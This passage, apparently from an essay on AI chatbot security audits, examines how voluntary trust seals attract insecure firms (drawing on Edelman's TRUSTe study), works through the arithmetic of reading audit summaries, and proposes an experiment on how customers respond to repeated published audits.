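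Full information didn't lead to ideal choices either. People who saw both scores avoided the low-quality systems, but they handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They lost about 20% compared with handing over every decision. This suggests that a few facts people can act on may provide most of the benefit of an audit summary, and that some customers will avoid a secure chatbot whatever the insurer publishes.

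It is harder for users to learn how secure a system is than how accurate it is. The participants saw how well a system had done after they used it, but a customer may never find out that a stranger opened their file.

Restaurant hygiene grades are a closer real-world comparison for repeated, published audits. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which displaying inspection results improved hygiene and moved customers towards restaurants with better grades. They also cite an example from healthcare, where published report cards led some providers to select their patients to improve their scores. An AI company could similarly improve its audit results by choosing a narrow scope, such as auditing the chat window but not the refund tool.

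### How a seal can end up on the wrong products

When companies can choose whether to apply for a security seal, the least secure may have the most to gain from it, which economists call adverse selection. A numerical example shows how this can make a seal a sign of weaker security.

Suppose 1,000 companies offer chatbots, and 900 of them are secure. A seal costs money and requires only a questionnaire. Most of the secure companies already have a good reputation, so only 20% buy it. Of the insecure companies, 60% buy it to reassure customers. The table compares this seal with one that requires a real test. The test fails 90% of the insecure applicants and, by mistake, 5% of the secure ones.

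| Group | Secure | Insecure | Share insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire only: with the seal | 180 | 60 | 25% |
| Questionnaire only: without the seal | 720 | 40 | 5% |
| Real test: with the seal | 171 | 6 | 3% |
| Real test: without the seal | 729 | 94 | 11% |

With the questionnaire, a customer who looks for the seal is almost five times as likely to get an insecure chatbot as one who avoids it. A seal is evidence of security only if secure companies are more likely to have it than insecure ones. In this example, even a test that passed every secure applicant would have to reject more than two-thirds of the insecure applicants for the seal to indicate security.

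Something like this happened with privacy seals on websites. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites, entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. The software also downloaded any programs it found, installed them on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, failed these checks (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of those without one.

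TRUSTe charged the companies it certified up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on their own statements. Edelman cites a report that it had withdrawn only two certifications in ten years. Of 287 sites with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau (BBB), 3 failed. About seven would have failed at the general rate, so the difference could be due to chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, those with the BBB seal were estimated to do worse than others, but that difference was not significant either.

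Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor's tests didn't match TRUSTe's rules. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal. TRUSTe could therefore argue that the study judged its members by standards they hadn't agreed to meet. But users who saw a general promise of trust would probably have cared about spyware too. Sites with complex features might also fail more tests because they have more to test. When the comparison covered only sites with forms or downloads, TRUSTe's members still did worse, but by a smaller margin.

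When an early version of the study circulated, TRUSTe (2006) rejected its conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Those figures are compatible with adverse selection. In the chatbot example, if the questionnaire turned away 12% of the 240 applicants and every rejected company was insecure, about 15% of the companies with the seal would still be insecure, compared with 9% of those without it.

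Customers should eventually learn to ignore a seal like TRUSTe's, but they may take years. None of TRUSTe's first 28 members in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later checks, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites then profited from. The study judged past members by their recent behaviour, so it can't show what they were like in 1998. Seals also seem to have influenced purchases. Baye and Morgan, whom Edelman cites, found that merchants on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers if they had a seal.

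AI schemes that rely on self-assessment, such as Level 1 of STAR for AI, have the same weakness in principle. Outsiders who read a published report can check what the seal is based on. The Illinois act removes one source of adverse selection by requiring audits of large developers.

### Reading three short statements

Suppose a policyholder is comparing three insurers' chatbots before uploading medical bills. The insurers' websites describe the chatbots' latest security audits as "28 findings, all fixed", "no findings" and "report on request".

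A report with no findings can be a sign of a superficial audit, even though it sounds more reassuring than one with 28. The two WhatsApp audits recorded 21 and 28 findings on a system that its designers had built around privacy, so a skilled auditor who finds nothing is unusual. Suppose half of all audits are thorough and half superficial, and that 1 in 20 thorough audits ends with no findings, compared with 12 in 20 superficial ones. Then 12 of every 13 audits with no findings would be superficial.

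The policyholder can estimate the remaining risk in the same way. Suppose 30% of such chatbots start with a flaw that exposes customers' files, and a thorough audit has a 60% chance of catching it, while a superficial one has a 10% chance. If a thorough auditor examines every chatbot and the insurers fix whatever the auditor catches, 12% of the chatbots still have the flaw. If a superficial auditor finds nothing in a chatbot, there is still about a 28% chance that it has the flaw, close to the 30% before the audit.

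The policyholder should still ask who checked the fixes before accepting "all fixed". Trail of Bits marked only 16 of its 28 WhatsApp findings as resolved. If some findings concern planted instructions, "fixed" may mean only that the old attacks stopped working. The 12% figure also doesn't account for the possibility that many findings are a sign of careless construction, in which case more flaws than usual may remain.

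The insurer may offer a "report on request" but still refuse to show it to a policyholder, as companies usually do with SOC 2 reports. Good and bad companies both refuse, so a refusal is only a weak warning sign, and the estimate should stay close to 30%.

| Statement | A useful question | An answer that should raise trust |
|---|---|---|
| "28 findings, all fixed" | Who confirmed the fixes, and how? | The auditor tried new versions of each attack |
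| "No findings" | What did the auditor test, and for how long? | Ten days on the whole chatbot, including stored files, by a named firm |
| "Report on request" | Can a customer read it, or at least a summary? | Yes, with the scope, the dates and any open flaws |

Reaching these conclusions takes careful reading and some arithmetic. None of the experiments on labels showed people statements like these, so it is unknown whether ordinary customers would prefer the chatbot with 28 repaired flaws or avoid it.

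### An experiment on repeated, published audits

No study has directly tested how people respond to the published results of several security audits of the same AI product when researchers know how secure the product is. The label studies measured stated trust in imaginary systems, and Erlei's team measured choices between systems of known accuracy. A better experiment would combine real choices, known security and repeated reports.

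The researchers could build several pairs of chatbots that look and perform alike, except that one in each pair has a serious security flaw, such as an open storage folder. Professional auditors who didn't know which was which would examine both and write the reports. Some insecure chatbots would get favourable reports because the auditors missed the flaw, as happens in real audits.

Each participant would use one chatbot and be assigned at random to one of four groups:

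- people who see nothing about security
- people who see a seal that both companies earned by filling in a questionnaire
- people who see "security report available on request"
- people who see a one-page summary with the auditor's name, the scope, the dates, the number of findings by severity, and any flaws still open

Each participant would receive $10 and a set of invented medical bills. Uploading the bills to the chatbot would save time and earn another $5, but anyone who uploaded them to an insecure chatbot would lose the $10. Participants would learn of any loss only at the end of the study, because real customers rarely find out quickly. The researchers would record how much people said they trusted the chatbot, whether they uploaded the bills, and whether they opened the report.

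The main result for each group would be the gap from the table of medical-bill uploads at the start:

gap = share who upload to the secure chatbot − share who upload to the insecure one

Judged by this measure, a seal that raised both shares equally would score zero, however much people said they liked it.

The study would have to start with about 9,000 people, assuming 30% drop out, which is more than three times as many as the warning-label experiment. If each group has n people for each chatbot type, and about half of them upload the bills, the standard error of the difference between two groups' gaps is about 1/√n. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points requires a standard error of about 3.6 points, so n must be about 780. With four groups and two chatbot types, roughly 6,300 people must complete the study.

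To test how the frequency of reports affects trust, the study could run for 18 months. Half of the people in the summary group would get a new report every six months and the others once a year. Between reports, the researchers would repair some of the insecure chatbots and introduce flaws into some of the secure ones. Twice-yearly reports should help people respond sooner to these changes, but only if they keep reading. The security ratings that researchers emailed to Asian firms had no clear effect by the third email, so people may lose interest.

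A further stage could test whether an audit restores trust after a breach. Both chatbots in a pair would leak some of the invented bills, and the researchers would tell all participants. Only one company would then fix the cause. Half of the participants would see a new audit of their chatbot. If the audit brought people back to both chatbots equally, it would have restored the companies' reputations without helping customers.

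People in a study pay more attention than people in a hurry to file a claim, and $10 is a small loss compared with a leaked medical history. A real company could avoid both problems by showing its audit page to a random half of new customers and counting how many sign up. Edelman points out that websites can test seals this way. But the company would have only one product, whose security is uncertain, so it would learn whether the page attracted customers but not whether they were right to trust it.
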